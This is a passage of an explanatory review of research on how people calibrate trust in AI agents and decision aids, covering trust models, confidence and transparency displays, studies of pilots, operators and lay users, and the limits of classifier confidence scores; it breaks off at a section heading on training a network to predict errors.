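# How Intelligent Agents Can Show People Whether They Deserve Trust

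## What it means to judge whether an agent deserves trust

In research on people and machines, an agent is a robot or software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. Examples include self-driving cars and programs that recommend diagnoses or write and run code. A person and an agent who work towards a shared goal, each with their own role, form a human-machine team, and the person has to keep deciding how much to leave to the agent. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem early on among pilots, ships' crews and process plant operators. It now comes up in hospitals, in courts and on phones.

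*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) describes an examiner at a parole hearing who must decide whether an inmate should leave prison. An agent that has reviewed the inmate's record recommends refusing parole, but the examiner would grant it. The examiner carries the legal and ethical responsibility for the decision, and must either accept the agent's recommendation or override it.

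People in this position sometimes trust the agent too much and sometimes too little. Some side with the machine out of habit, which researchers call automation bias. Others reject its advice as soon as it conflicts with their own view, which is known as algorithm aversion. Cancro and colleagues cite an estimate that judges could have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9%, with no rise in crime, had they agreed with an agent that predicted which defendants would fail to appear in court. They also cite the operators of a Patriot missile battery who trusted the system's course of action and shot down a Royal Air Force jet.

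Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work treats as a founding text, distinguishes how much a person ought to trust from how trust grows. A calculation of probabilities, costs and benefits gives the level of trust a person ought to have, but it describes poorly how trust grows, because people feel trust as well as reason about it. The feeling can carry information. In a gambling experiment that the review describes, healthy players showed a stress response on the skin when about to make risky choices, and began to avoid those choices, before they consciously recognised the risk. But the feeling can also come from things that don't improve an agent's answers. Devitt's *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2018) reports a senior Apple developer's view that people trust the assistant Siri more when its voice is better.

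### Relying on an agent and judging its conduct

A normative judgement is a judgement about what ought to be, and the examiner has two to make. The first is whether to rely on the agent in a choice that is still open. This depends on whether accepting its recommendation is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. The second is whether the agent acted rightly, and the answer depends on the principles used to judge conduct.

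Whether an agent's recommendation is reliable and whether the agent reached it properly are separate questions. Suppose the agent predicts reoffending well, partly by counting the street an inmate grew up on against him. The examiner may have good reason to expect the prediction to come true and equally good reason to object to how the agent reached it. Or suppose the agent handled the record faultlessly, but the record lacked a job offer that reached the examiner this morning. The examiner should then give the recommendation little weight, but has no reason to fault the agent.

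Acting rightly also takes more than following rules. Devitt imagines a driver who finds a branch blocking the road after a storm. She checks that the way is clear, crosses the double yellow lines to get round it, and earns no blame, although strictly she has broken the law. A self-driving car could be judged the same way only if it had some working grasp of what counts as an obstruction and what counts as safe. Researchers can often score people's reliance on an agent against outcomes, but they have no comparable standard for scoring judgements of its conduct. This makes those judgements harder to study, as when people morally disapprove of a robot that breaks a rule.

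### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about managers and employees, but automation researchers adopted its definition of trust: the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Something of value has to be at stake. Predictability is not enough, because employees are unlikely to risk bringing bad news to a boss who predictably punishes people for it.

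Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an agent's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one feels about the agent. Lee and See class trust as an attitude. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on. Devitt describes the opposite case, in which people who want an app's service accept its privacy terms even though they distrust the app. Someone who counts how often the examiner follows the agent is therefore measuring reliance and can only guess at trust.

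An agent's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which it has the qualities that would justify relying on it for a given task, while its perceived trustworthiness is the degree to which a particular person believes it has those qualities.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed decades of proposals about what makes someone trustworthy, which named anywhere from one characteristic to ten, and settled on three. Ability is competence within a domain, and it often doesn't carry over to others, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is good will towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A firm that pursues profit above all else does keep to a principle, but people who reject that principle won't see the firm as having integrity.

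Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and Mayer and colleagues use the example of a possible mentor to show why each matters. A brilliant and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might report mistakes the employee had confessed, for the good of the company. A mentor who means well but does not know how the organisation works could wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong person.

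Lee and See use a version made for machines, which goes back to earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray. It replaces ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. It replaces integrity with process, meaning how well the automation's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. It replaces benevolence with purpose, meaning how far people use the automation for what its designers intended.

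Translating the older notions of trust into performance, process and purpose loses some of their meaning. An algorithm can suit the situation and still rely on a ground that the examiner would reject, like the street in the example above. A tool that people use exactly as its designers intended may serve the vendor better than the user. Performance, process and purpose are adequate for deciding whether to rely on an agent, but the older notion of integrity, which requires acceptable principles, is better for judging whether it acted rightly.

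Calibrated trust matches an agent's actual trustworthiness, overtrust exceeds it and undertrust falls short of it. Cancro and colleagues trace the idea of calibration to a 1987 paper by Muir, who wrote that a human supervisor must learn to set trust at a level that corresponds to the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate undertrust with operators in some paper mills who refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

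Lee and See describe two more properties of trust that matter as much as its average level. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function of the agent or a particular moment. An examiner whose trust is right on average may still trust the agent equally on its best and worst cases.

### From cues to a verdict

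People infer an agent's trustworthiness from cues because they cannot observe it directly. A cue is anything observable that they use to make this judgment, such as a confidence score, an apology, a voice, a company logo or an obvious mistake. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which is adapted from psychological theories of how people judge one another's hidden traits. For example, someone might meet a talkative person in colourful clothes and infer that they are an extravert.

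Schlicker and colleagues' model starts with a person's standards, represented as a list of requirements. An agent's actual trustworthiness is how well it meets those requirements for a given task at a given time. Someone new to a diagnostic task might reasonably accept an agent that is right 85% of the time, because that is better than they could do alone, while an expert might want 95%. An agent's trustworthiness can also differ between two people with the same requirements. For example, a skin-cancer classifier that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin meets a 90% accuracy requirement for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

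Perceived trustworthiness is the person's judgment of how well the agent meets their standards, some of which they may be unable to judge for lack of evidence. Because actual trustworthiness also depends on those standards, people can raise it by asking less of the agent, an awkward consequence that Schlicker and colleagues accept. Asking less may be sensible for a user who expected perfection, but it would be a poor way for a parole examiner to resolve a doubt, since the inmate and the public also have a stake in the standard.

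For the filled-in list to match the facts, four things have to go right. They are easiest to see at the hearing.

- **Relevance.** The cue has to go with the quality in question. The agent's past results on similar inmates do. The popularity of the brand does so only weakly, and a human-like manner may not do so at all, because a maker can give one to any agent, good or bad.
- **Availability.** The examiner must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the data on which the developers trained the agent would be highly relevant, and users often have no access to it.
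- **Detection.** The examiner has to notice it. Information behind a faint link on a crowded screen is available, and a busy examiner may never see it.
- **Utilisation.** The examiner has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people tend to let a few experiences of their own outweigh the results of large-scale tests, and errors at the start of an acquaintance with a system count for more than the same errors later on.

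A cue that fails on any of the four cannot help someone assess the agent accurately. The scheme also shows where a fix is needed, because Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. An examiner who noticed every available cue and weighed each one properly has made a justified assessment, but it may still be inaccurate if the agent handles this kind of case badly and nothing on the screen reveals it. The agent's makers would then have to supply the missing cue, because more training for the examiner would not help.

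The model is a conceptual proposal, presented without an experiment. It leaves open how people combine several cues into one judgment, which Schlicker and colleagues call an empirical question. They suspect that the process is far from simple addition, and that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can change the overall judgment.

People may judge an agent favourably and still not rely on it, because the trust they need depends on the stakes. In Devitt's illustrative numbers, someone might need to trust a brain surgeon at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a shop assistant at only 0.65. A pepper-picking robot may be acceptable if it drops one pepper in ten, but nobody would accept that rate from a robot lifting children out of a boat, even if both ran the same software.

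### Warranted and expensive cues

Designers deliberately supply many cues that people can use to judge an agent. Transparency means making an agent's goals, reasons, limits and expected results visible to the people who work with it. A self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, how well it did it and where it fell short. A trust violation is an act or failure that lowers a person's trust. After one, an agent may attempt trust repair with an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise. All of these cues can mislead. For example, a developer can program a convincing apology into a bad agent as easily as into a good one.

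A warranted cue varies with the agent's trustworthiness. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents this idea as a checklist for designers: the maker must use the cue truthfully, the cue must reflect the ability, benevolence or integrity of the underlying system, and it must lead its intended audience to a well-calibrated judgement.

Researchers can test the last requirement by making the system better or worse while keeping the same kind of cue, then checking whether people's trust changes to match. Designers can seldom run such a test for every feature, so Liao and Sundar offer a rule of thumb. A cue is more likely to meet the requirement if users are able and motivated to examine it carefully, or if it does not trigger a misleading mental shortcut. In their example of such a shortcut, people assume an agent is capable because it offers explanations,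 without considering what the explanations contain. An honest and relevant explanation can therefore still produce overtrust.

Liao and Sundar draw on evolutionary theory to guard against dishonest cues. In that theory, a signal stays reliable if sending it is too demanding for those who lack the quality it advertises. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend that the industry favour cues that take substantial resources to produce, such as comprehensive documentation, positive audit trails and certification by an established review board, over those that take few, such as a bare accuracy figure. They concede that this could force small firms out of the market.

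In the evolutionary theory, a signal has to cost more for those who lack the quality it advertises. Spending money doesn't meet this condition, because a rich company with a poor agent can pay for thick documentation. An audit fits the theory better, since a bad agent makes a good result harder to get. Expense doesn't guarantee calibration either. Liao and Sundar rank a user-friendly display of explanations as more expensive than an accuracy figure, yet explanations trigger the misleading shortcut.

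### What a signal is worth

Cancro and colleagues correctly note that an agent's overall accuracy can't show whether it is right in a particular case. If the agent got 99% right in testing, the examiner still can't tell whether this inmate is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether the case even resembles those in the test. But overall accuracy is enough to decide what to do when the examiner has nothing better to go on, and some arithmetic shows what a further signal has to add.

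Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the person working with it is right on 70% of any set of cases. With no other information, the best policy is to accept all the agent's answers, which gives 80 right answers. If the person instead expresses 80% trust by accepting 80 answers at random and deciding the other 20 cases alone, the expected total is 78, with 64 from the agent and 14 from the person.

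Now suppose a signal marks some cases as doubtful, flagging 10 of the agent's 20 errors and 8 of its 80 correct answers. The person accepts the 82 unflagged cases, of which 72 are right. They decide the 18 flagged cases alone and get 70% of those right, or 12.6 on average. The total is 84.6 correct decisions.

If the same number of flags were placed at random, the 82 accepted cases would contain 65.6 right answers, and the person's 12.6 would bring the total to 78.2. The two signals may look identical to the person, with the same mark on the screen and the same extra work, but the uninformative one leaves the team worse off than having no signal.

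| What the person does | Right answers expected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Decides every case alone | 70 |
| Accepts 80 cases at random and decides 20 | 78 |
| Decides 18 cases flagged at random | 78.2 |
| Accepts everything | 80 |
| Decides the 18 cases flagged by the informative signal | 84.6 |
| Decides exactly the 20 cases that the agent gets wrong | 94 |

If *n* is the number of flagged cases, *h* the person's accuracy on them and *a* the agent's accuracy on them, checking the flagged cases yields *n* × (*h* − *a*) more correct answers than accepting everything. Here the agent is right on only 8 of the 18 flagged cases, about 44%, so the gain is 18 × (0.70 − 0.444), or 4.6. With random flags, the agent keeps its usual 80% accuracy on the flagged cases, and the gain becomes a loss of 1.8. A signal that caught the same 10 errors could also flag up to 23 correct answers and still help.

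The weakest assumption here is that the person is right 70% of the time on any set of cases, since cases that are hard for the agent may be hard for people too. If the person got only half the flagged cases right, the total would fall to 81%, and if they got fewer than 44% right, the flags would do harm. The gain also depends on the person noticing the flags. Someone who notices a random half of them gets half the gain, for a total of 82.3%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a team does better than either member alone, as this one does at 84.6%. It depends on the person accepting the agent's answer where the agent is likely to be better and rejecting it where the agent is likely to be worse.

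### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but it sounds odd to say that they trust it. Devitt reports the traditional view that full trust seems to require a party with attitudes towards its own actions, one that could apologise for failing to do what it said it would. Autonomous systems carry out the tasks that programmers set them, but they don't care about people and have no wish of their own to keep a good reputation, so on this view they can offer only reliability.

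An experiment that Lee and See describe gives the objection some support. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator, although the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants' willingness to delegate depended on how they thought others saw them when they believed the partner was human, but not when they knew it was a machine. People seem to treat trust as mutual with other humans but not with machines.

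Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies to a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Lee and See observe that people attribute intentions to machines as the machines become more sophisticated and begin to speak. This explains how people can come to trust machines in the full sense, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

A better reply is that automation embodies its designers' intentions even if it has none of its own, as Lee and See write. Devitt similarly suggests that the philosophical tradition may need rethinking for autonomous systems, and instead offers a model from management research that divides trust into competence and integrity. People could then trust an autonomous system because it operates reliably and the organisation that built it has integrity, and the system itself might not need to show integrity.

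The outcome of this dispute matters little when deciding whether to rely on an agent. The examiner is exposed to the agent's mistakes whether or not the agent can care, and the arithmetic above is the same under either name. The outcome matters more when judging whether the agent acted rightly. If a machine cannot hold principles, then "it acted wrongly" is shorthand for a complaint against the people who built or deployed it, and an apology on its screen is worth only as much as their readiness to stand behind it.

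### Whether the studies measure trust

The other objection concerns research practice. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way. In a typical study, researchers make an AI tool better or worse and count how often users agree with its predictions and follow them. These counts measure behaviour, so researchers can report on calibrated trust without having measured anyone's trust.

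Schlicker and colleagues found that researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean three different things. Some mean a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Some mean a match between a person's trust and a property of the system, usually its accuracy. Others mean accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, which Schlicker and colleagues would call calibrated trusting behaviour. Measurements of this behaviour are still useful under that name, but they have to take the correct answers into account. Simply counting agreement with the system would rank a person who accepts its output in all 100 cases above one who overrides some of them and gets 84.6 right. Questionnaires are not an easy alternative. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used one for mixing questions about trustworthiness, trust and familiarity.

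Benk and Sokol go further in their main claim, which is that trust calibration suits only what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options, the possible outcomes and the goal are all known. Their example of a large world is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurement of distance, but distance was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Before consulting the tool, the hiker had thought of waiting, turning back or calling someone more experienced, but the tool compared only the two paths.

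Benk and Sokol do not reject trust calibration for well-defined problems. Their alternative is to judge a decision by how well the person framed it and chose a strategy. They admit that this is hard to do, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also address the argument that the field only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues, for instance, have used statistical decision theory to build a measure of reliance. Benk and Sokol reply that such a framework works only after someone has defined the problem.

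That answer seems right for cases like the 80-in-100 example, where each case has a correct answer that someone can eventually check. The parole hearing only partly fits that description. If the agent predicts that an inmate will reoffend, events can test the prediction only if the examiner grants release, so refusing parole also removes the evidence on whether the refusal was needed. The examiner also has to decide, before the agent's accuracy matters, whether predicted reoffending should count at all, and whether the sentence already served and the inmate's conduct in prison should count too.

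## Decision aids that display confidence, reasons and forecasts

Designers have long tried to show users which cases an agent will probably get wrong, which can't be told from its average accuracy. Much of the early evidence comes from cockpits and military control stations, where people must quickly accept or reject a machine's advice.

### A confidence display in the cockpit

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right recovery depends on where the ice is. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by doing roughly the opposite, so acting on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied an aid that uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to help pilots detect and handle icing.

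Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cabin. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence and how it had changed over time.

Pilots who saw updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the actual figure. A pilot who can see that the aid's confidence is low has reason to treat the first recovery attempt as a guess and watch what the aircraft does next.

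The groups were small, and instructors are probably better than most pilots at taking over when confidence drops.

### Goals, reasons and forecasts

A confidence reading doesn't show why an agent is likely to be wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes what else an operator might need to see. Its model builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. The model has a level of transparency to support each of these steps.

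At the first level, the display shows the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. On a map, a possible route might appear as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it.

The second level adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. In an example display from Chen and colleagues, the vehicles that can reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. If the agent passed over the closest vehicle, a large, faint icon would show the operator that the vehicle could arrive quickly but was poorly suited to the task.

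The third level covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty around the forecast. The levels don't have to build on one another. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people accept accurate advice and correct inaccurate advice more often. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an agent is unreliable should lower trust in it. Their table of possible outcomes includes one in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong agent but replaces its answer with another wrong one, so even a perfect warning would not lead to a correct decision.

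### A planner for uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students who played the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every student completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the display gave only basic information about the plans, in another it added the agent's reasoning, and in a third it added projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

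In each block the agent was wrong three times out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports, so a student who always accepted its advice would have been right 62.5% of the time. The students were best at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice when the screen showed all three levels. Their reported trust also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

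The source of the agent's errors probably contributed to this result. If a plan rests on three constraints and the commander has just dropped one of them, a student who can see the constraints can spot the problem. A display of reasons would do much less against an error in the agent's own data, because reasoning from a faulty sensor reading can look as sensible as any other. An agent often has no indication that it is wrong, so it cannot warn the person. Cancro and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also fail to notice that they lack it.

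The rise in reported trust is harder to interpret, because the agent was wrong equally often in all three blocks. The students may have trusted it too little at first, or they may have just liked a fuller display. The better evidence for the fuller display is that the students told good advice from bad more often.

### When more information stops helping

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed interface that showed uncertainty separately from the other forecasts. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review, compares the two experiments with others that applied the same model. In one of the others, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried a squad's supplies. In another, by Wright and colleagues, an agent suggested route changes for a convoy.

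| Experiment | Performance | Reported trust | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, first test | Best with all three levels | Rose with transparency | No increase | No increase |
| Planner, second test | Best with uncertainty shown | Rose with transparency | No increase | Longer |
| Supply robot | Understanding improved with forecasts, but not further with uncertainty | Highest with forecasts | No difference | No clear effect |
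| Convoy, with little information about the routes | Best with a short reason | Lowest with a short reason | No increase | No clear effect |

The convoy experiment, which had the oddest result, varied the agent's transparency. At the lowest level, participants learned only that the agent recommended a change of route. At a higher level, they also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. At the highest level, they also saw when the agent had received the information, in a message like "dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

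The short reason improved the choice of route and made people less likely to go along with the agent uncritically. When the display also included the time, participants did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust than people who had seen the short reason, so a researcher judging the displays by reported trust alone would have picked the two worse ones.

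The 2018 review suggests that the time was ambiguous. It might have meant that the fog was an hour old, or an hour away.

When Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment with information about both routes, the benefit of reasons mostly disappeared. People who can already see both routes have less need for the agent's explanation of one. Participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with reasons than other participants, and the reasons seemed to hurt them more than they helped anyone else.

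Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies of this kind for the Australian defence department. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse, and the results for trust and usability were inconsistent. In the first planner test, for example, usability scores were higher when the interface showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), on the design of another planner interface based on the same model, reported that usability seemed to fall even as performance rose.

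### Two meanings of confidence

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) studied confidence and explanations in AI-assisted decisions. They concluded that "unlike confidence, explanation did not seem to affect participants' trust." This appears to agree with McGuirl and Sarter on confidence and to disagree with Mercado and colleagues on reasons, but Cancro and colleagues point out that the agreement on confidence comes partly from using the same word for different things. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used "confidence" for a historical success rate, as in "correct 8 times out of 10 in cases like this one". McGuirl and Sarter used it for how closely the current case matched the cases on which the developers had trained the system.

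An agent's accuracy on similar cases is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept its recommendation than how closely the case matches its training data. Suppose the parole agent from the previous section has been right in 8 of 10 similar cases, and the examiner is usually right in 7 of 10. The examiner then has a reason to accept the recommendation. If the display instead shows that the inmate's record is a 90% match to the training data, the examiner can't compare that figure with their own accuracy. The agent may have seen thousands of young first offenders and still predict little better than chance, because half of them reoffend and nothing in the records distinguishes those who do from those who don't. The agent can also be accurate on a case unlike its training data if the case is easy.

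Closeness to familiar cases helps show whether the success rate applies at all. A rate of eight out of ten means little if the ten cases were nothing like the current one. Similarly, Cancro and colleagues would disregard an agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right if the agent is also very likely to be working outside its training data.

Cancro and colleagues class the explanations in that experiment as information about which inputs influenced the output. A person can see that age and prior convictions counted heavily without knowing whether the prediction is right. In Mercado and colleagues' study, students saw an agent's reasons in a task where outside information could contradict those reasons. Both results can hold if reasons mainly help people who have something to check them against.

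Confidence displays don't always help either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a later study of people managing uncrewed vehicles, found that transparency made participants better at judging when to use the automation. Information about the automation's confidence did not improve their accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The paper's proposed explanation is that its participants had only one task, while people in some earlier experiments that found a benefit also had a second task to do by hand. People with time to check the advice have less need for an estimate of how likely it is to be right. This explanation would also fit McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, in which the pilots also had to land an aircraft.

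### Seven kinds of information

Researchers use the same words for different things, so Cancro and colleagues sorted the information that agents give alongside their recommendations into seven kinds of content. The examples here adapt theirs to the parole hearing.

| Kind of content | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | How earlier cases like this one turned out | The inmate with the most similar record won parole and did not reoffend |
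| Sensitivity | How far an input would have to change to alter the output | At 29 instead of 26, the recommendation would have been release |
| Influence | Which inputs counted most | Prior convictions and age |
| Confidence or risk | The agent's estimate that it is right, or that something will happen | A 67% chance that this assessment is right |
| Past performance | How often the agent succeeded in relevant cases | Right in 8 of 10 cases like this one |
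| Uncertainty | How much the agent does not know | A 20% chance that the training data held no records of this kind |
| Rationale | The logic that led to the output | Refusal, because the inmate has nowhere to live |

Under this scheme, McGuirl and Sarter's display showed uncertainty, and the "confidence" in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's study was past performance. The planner's full display combined several kinds of information, so the first planner experiment can't show which of them produced the effect.

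Cancro and colleagues distinguish two forms of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted, as with the first offenders whose records don't reveal who will reoffend. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, and developers can reduce it by collecting more. The examiner would want to know which form is present, since a call to the inmate's probation officer might settle epistemic uncertainty but could do little about aleatoric uncertainty.

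The rest of the taxonomy concerns delivery. Modality is the form of the message, which can be sentences (as chatbots usually use to express doubt), numbers or graphics. Chen and colleagues reviewed the evidence on these forms and found it mixed. People misjudge extreme probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds increase from 19:1 to 99:1. Some experiments found that people reason better with frequencies, such as 8 out of 10, while others found no improvement. In a simulated air traffic task, a graphic of the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than the system's single probability. Chen and colleagues recommended favoring graphics or ranges and training users to read them.

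A display is interactive if the person can explore the information, for example by changing the inmate's age to see whether the recommendation changes. Most of the displays here show a fixed message.

A robot can give its reasons before it acts, along with its recommendation, or afterwards, when someone asks why it behaved as it did. Designers can also hold a cue back until a person's trust seems too high or too low. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* used this approach with people supervising a drone.

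Of the seven kinds, Cancro and colleagues prefer uncertainty and sensitivity, which they expect to expose a mismatch between the training data and the case at hand. They want designers to show these graphically, before or with the recommendation. They base this judgement on the causes of agents' errors. Their survey did not test the seven kinds against one another, and they list that comparison as future work.

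### Building a cue from the evidence

Designers who use a taxonomy to choose what to show must still decide how to show it. de Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014) proposed a method for this in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*. They first listed the information that could influence a person's judgement of trust, then designed visual cues that show the risk and uncertainty of the information behind the agent's advice. They wanted operators to judge the agent by the state of its evidence. They applied the method to automation that manages missions for several uncrewed vehicles, with cues for five levels of evidence.

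Chen and colleagues describe an icon that packs the five levels together:

- the current support for a plan and its known risk
- the best current assumption and the net risk
- disagreement about the risk
- missing information about the risk
- the quality of the evidence

A route with no known threats could look safe at the first level but much less safe at the fourth if no aircraft had photographed half of it. A single percentage would hide whether anyone had looked for threats there, which ought to affect what the operator does next.

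Chen and colleagues objected that the icon had too many combinations of colour, position and panel to remember, and that two states could look nearly identical. An operator under pressure could easily misread it.

### Showing lay users what a model can't do

Unlike instructor pilots and trained operators, members of the public who check a mole with a phone app can't be expected to learn a complicated display. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (May 2026), a paper on explainable AI, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested whether a frank introduction would help people like them. The 418 participants, all in the UK, roughly matched the population by sex, age and region.

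Each participant looked at 15 predictions about photographs of skin lesions, each with three cues. The first was the classifier's melanoma score, from 0 to 100. The second was a saliency map marking the parts of the image that had most influenced the score, with an outline of the lesion drawn by a human expert. The third was a reliability score, which compares how the network processes the image with how it processed the most similar training images. A low reliability score means the image is unlike those in the training data. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study had worked with much the same idea, called confidence.

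The researchers deliberately included cases where the cues conflicted. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the saliency map overlapped the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was only 11. The first two cues indicated a near-certain melanoma, and only the reliability score showed that the image was unlike those the classifier was trained on.

Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw either two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Ventura and colleagues expected this introduction to produce the best-calibrated trust.

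People in the fifth group trusted the individual predictions about 6 points more on a 100-point scale than people who had seen no examples, and their estimates of the predictions' accuracy were higher by a similar amount. A 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. If hearing about a weakness had any effect, it seems to have made people slightly more trusting.

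The warning may have had no effect. The group without examples lacked both the examples and the warning that the fifth group saw. The cleaner comparison is with the people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and that difference in trust was not statistically significant. Ventura and colleagues do report that the warning affected calibration, measured as the distance between people's ratings and the classifier's real performance. But this result also comes mainly from the comparison with the group that saw no examples, and for trust it held for only three of six performance measures.

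A general warning, like an overall accuracy figure, applies equally to all 15 predictions, so it does not show which ones to doubt. The reliability score that participants saw was better suited to that.

Each person saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the classifier's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

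Part of the effect could come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, people who saw a set on which the classifier was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw a 50% set would be off by 20 points. The set would then explain much of the variation in calibration even if nobody had noticed how accurate the classifier was. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people responded to them, but weakly.

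The participants' calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could learn how the display behaved but not when it was wrong. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, by contrast, could see whether the aircraft responded when they acted on the aid's advice. The participants also gave nearly the same answers when asked how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

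## An image classifier that asks for help when it expects to be wrong

If an agent always displays its confidence, the person has to notice when the number drops. An agent that asks for help only when it is likely to be wrong takes less of the person's attention, but it has to predict its own errors well. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues built such a system at HRL Laboratories, a research company, and tested it on people labelling photographs (*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, 2025).

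In an experiment by Ingram and colleagues, showing people an image classifier's confidence did not make them trust it more. Warmsley and colleagues started from this result and suspected that the problem was the number shown, which was the classifier's class probability.

### What a class probability measures

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its last step produces one number for each class, called the class probability, and these numbers add up to 1. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and developers often treat that number as the classifier's confidence.

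Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) point out in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that a classifier's largest class probability tends to be high whether or not the label is right. If a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", it reports 70% confidence in a wrong answer. Ordinary training does not make these probabilities match the classifier's success rate, and they are usually too high. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a classifier gave its chosen labels an average probability of 98.1% but was right on 92.4% of the pictures.

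Confidence scores that are generally too high can still be useful if they are lower for errors than for correct labels. Suppose a classifier gave every correct label 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. A person reading "95%" would be badly misled, but a program that asked for help below 0.97 would catch every error. A good confidence score therefore has two separate properties. Its level matches the success rate, and it ranks errors below correct labels. Class probability is poor at the first and fairly good at the second.

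### Training a second network to predict errors

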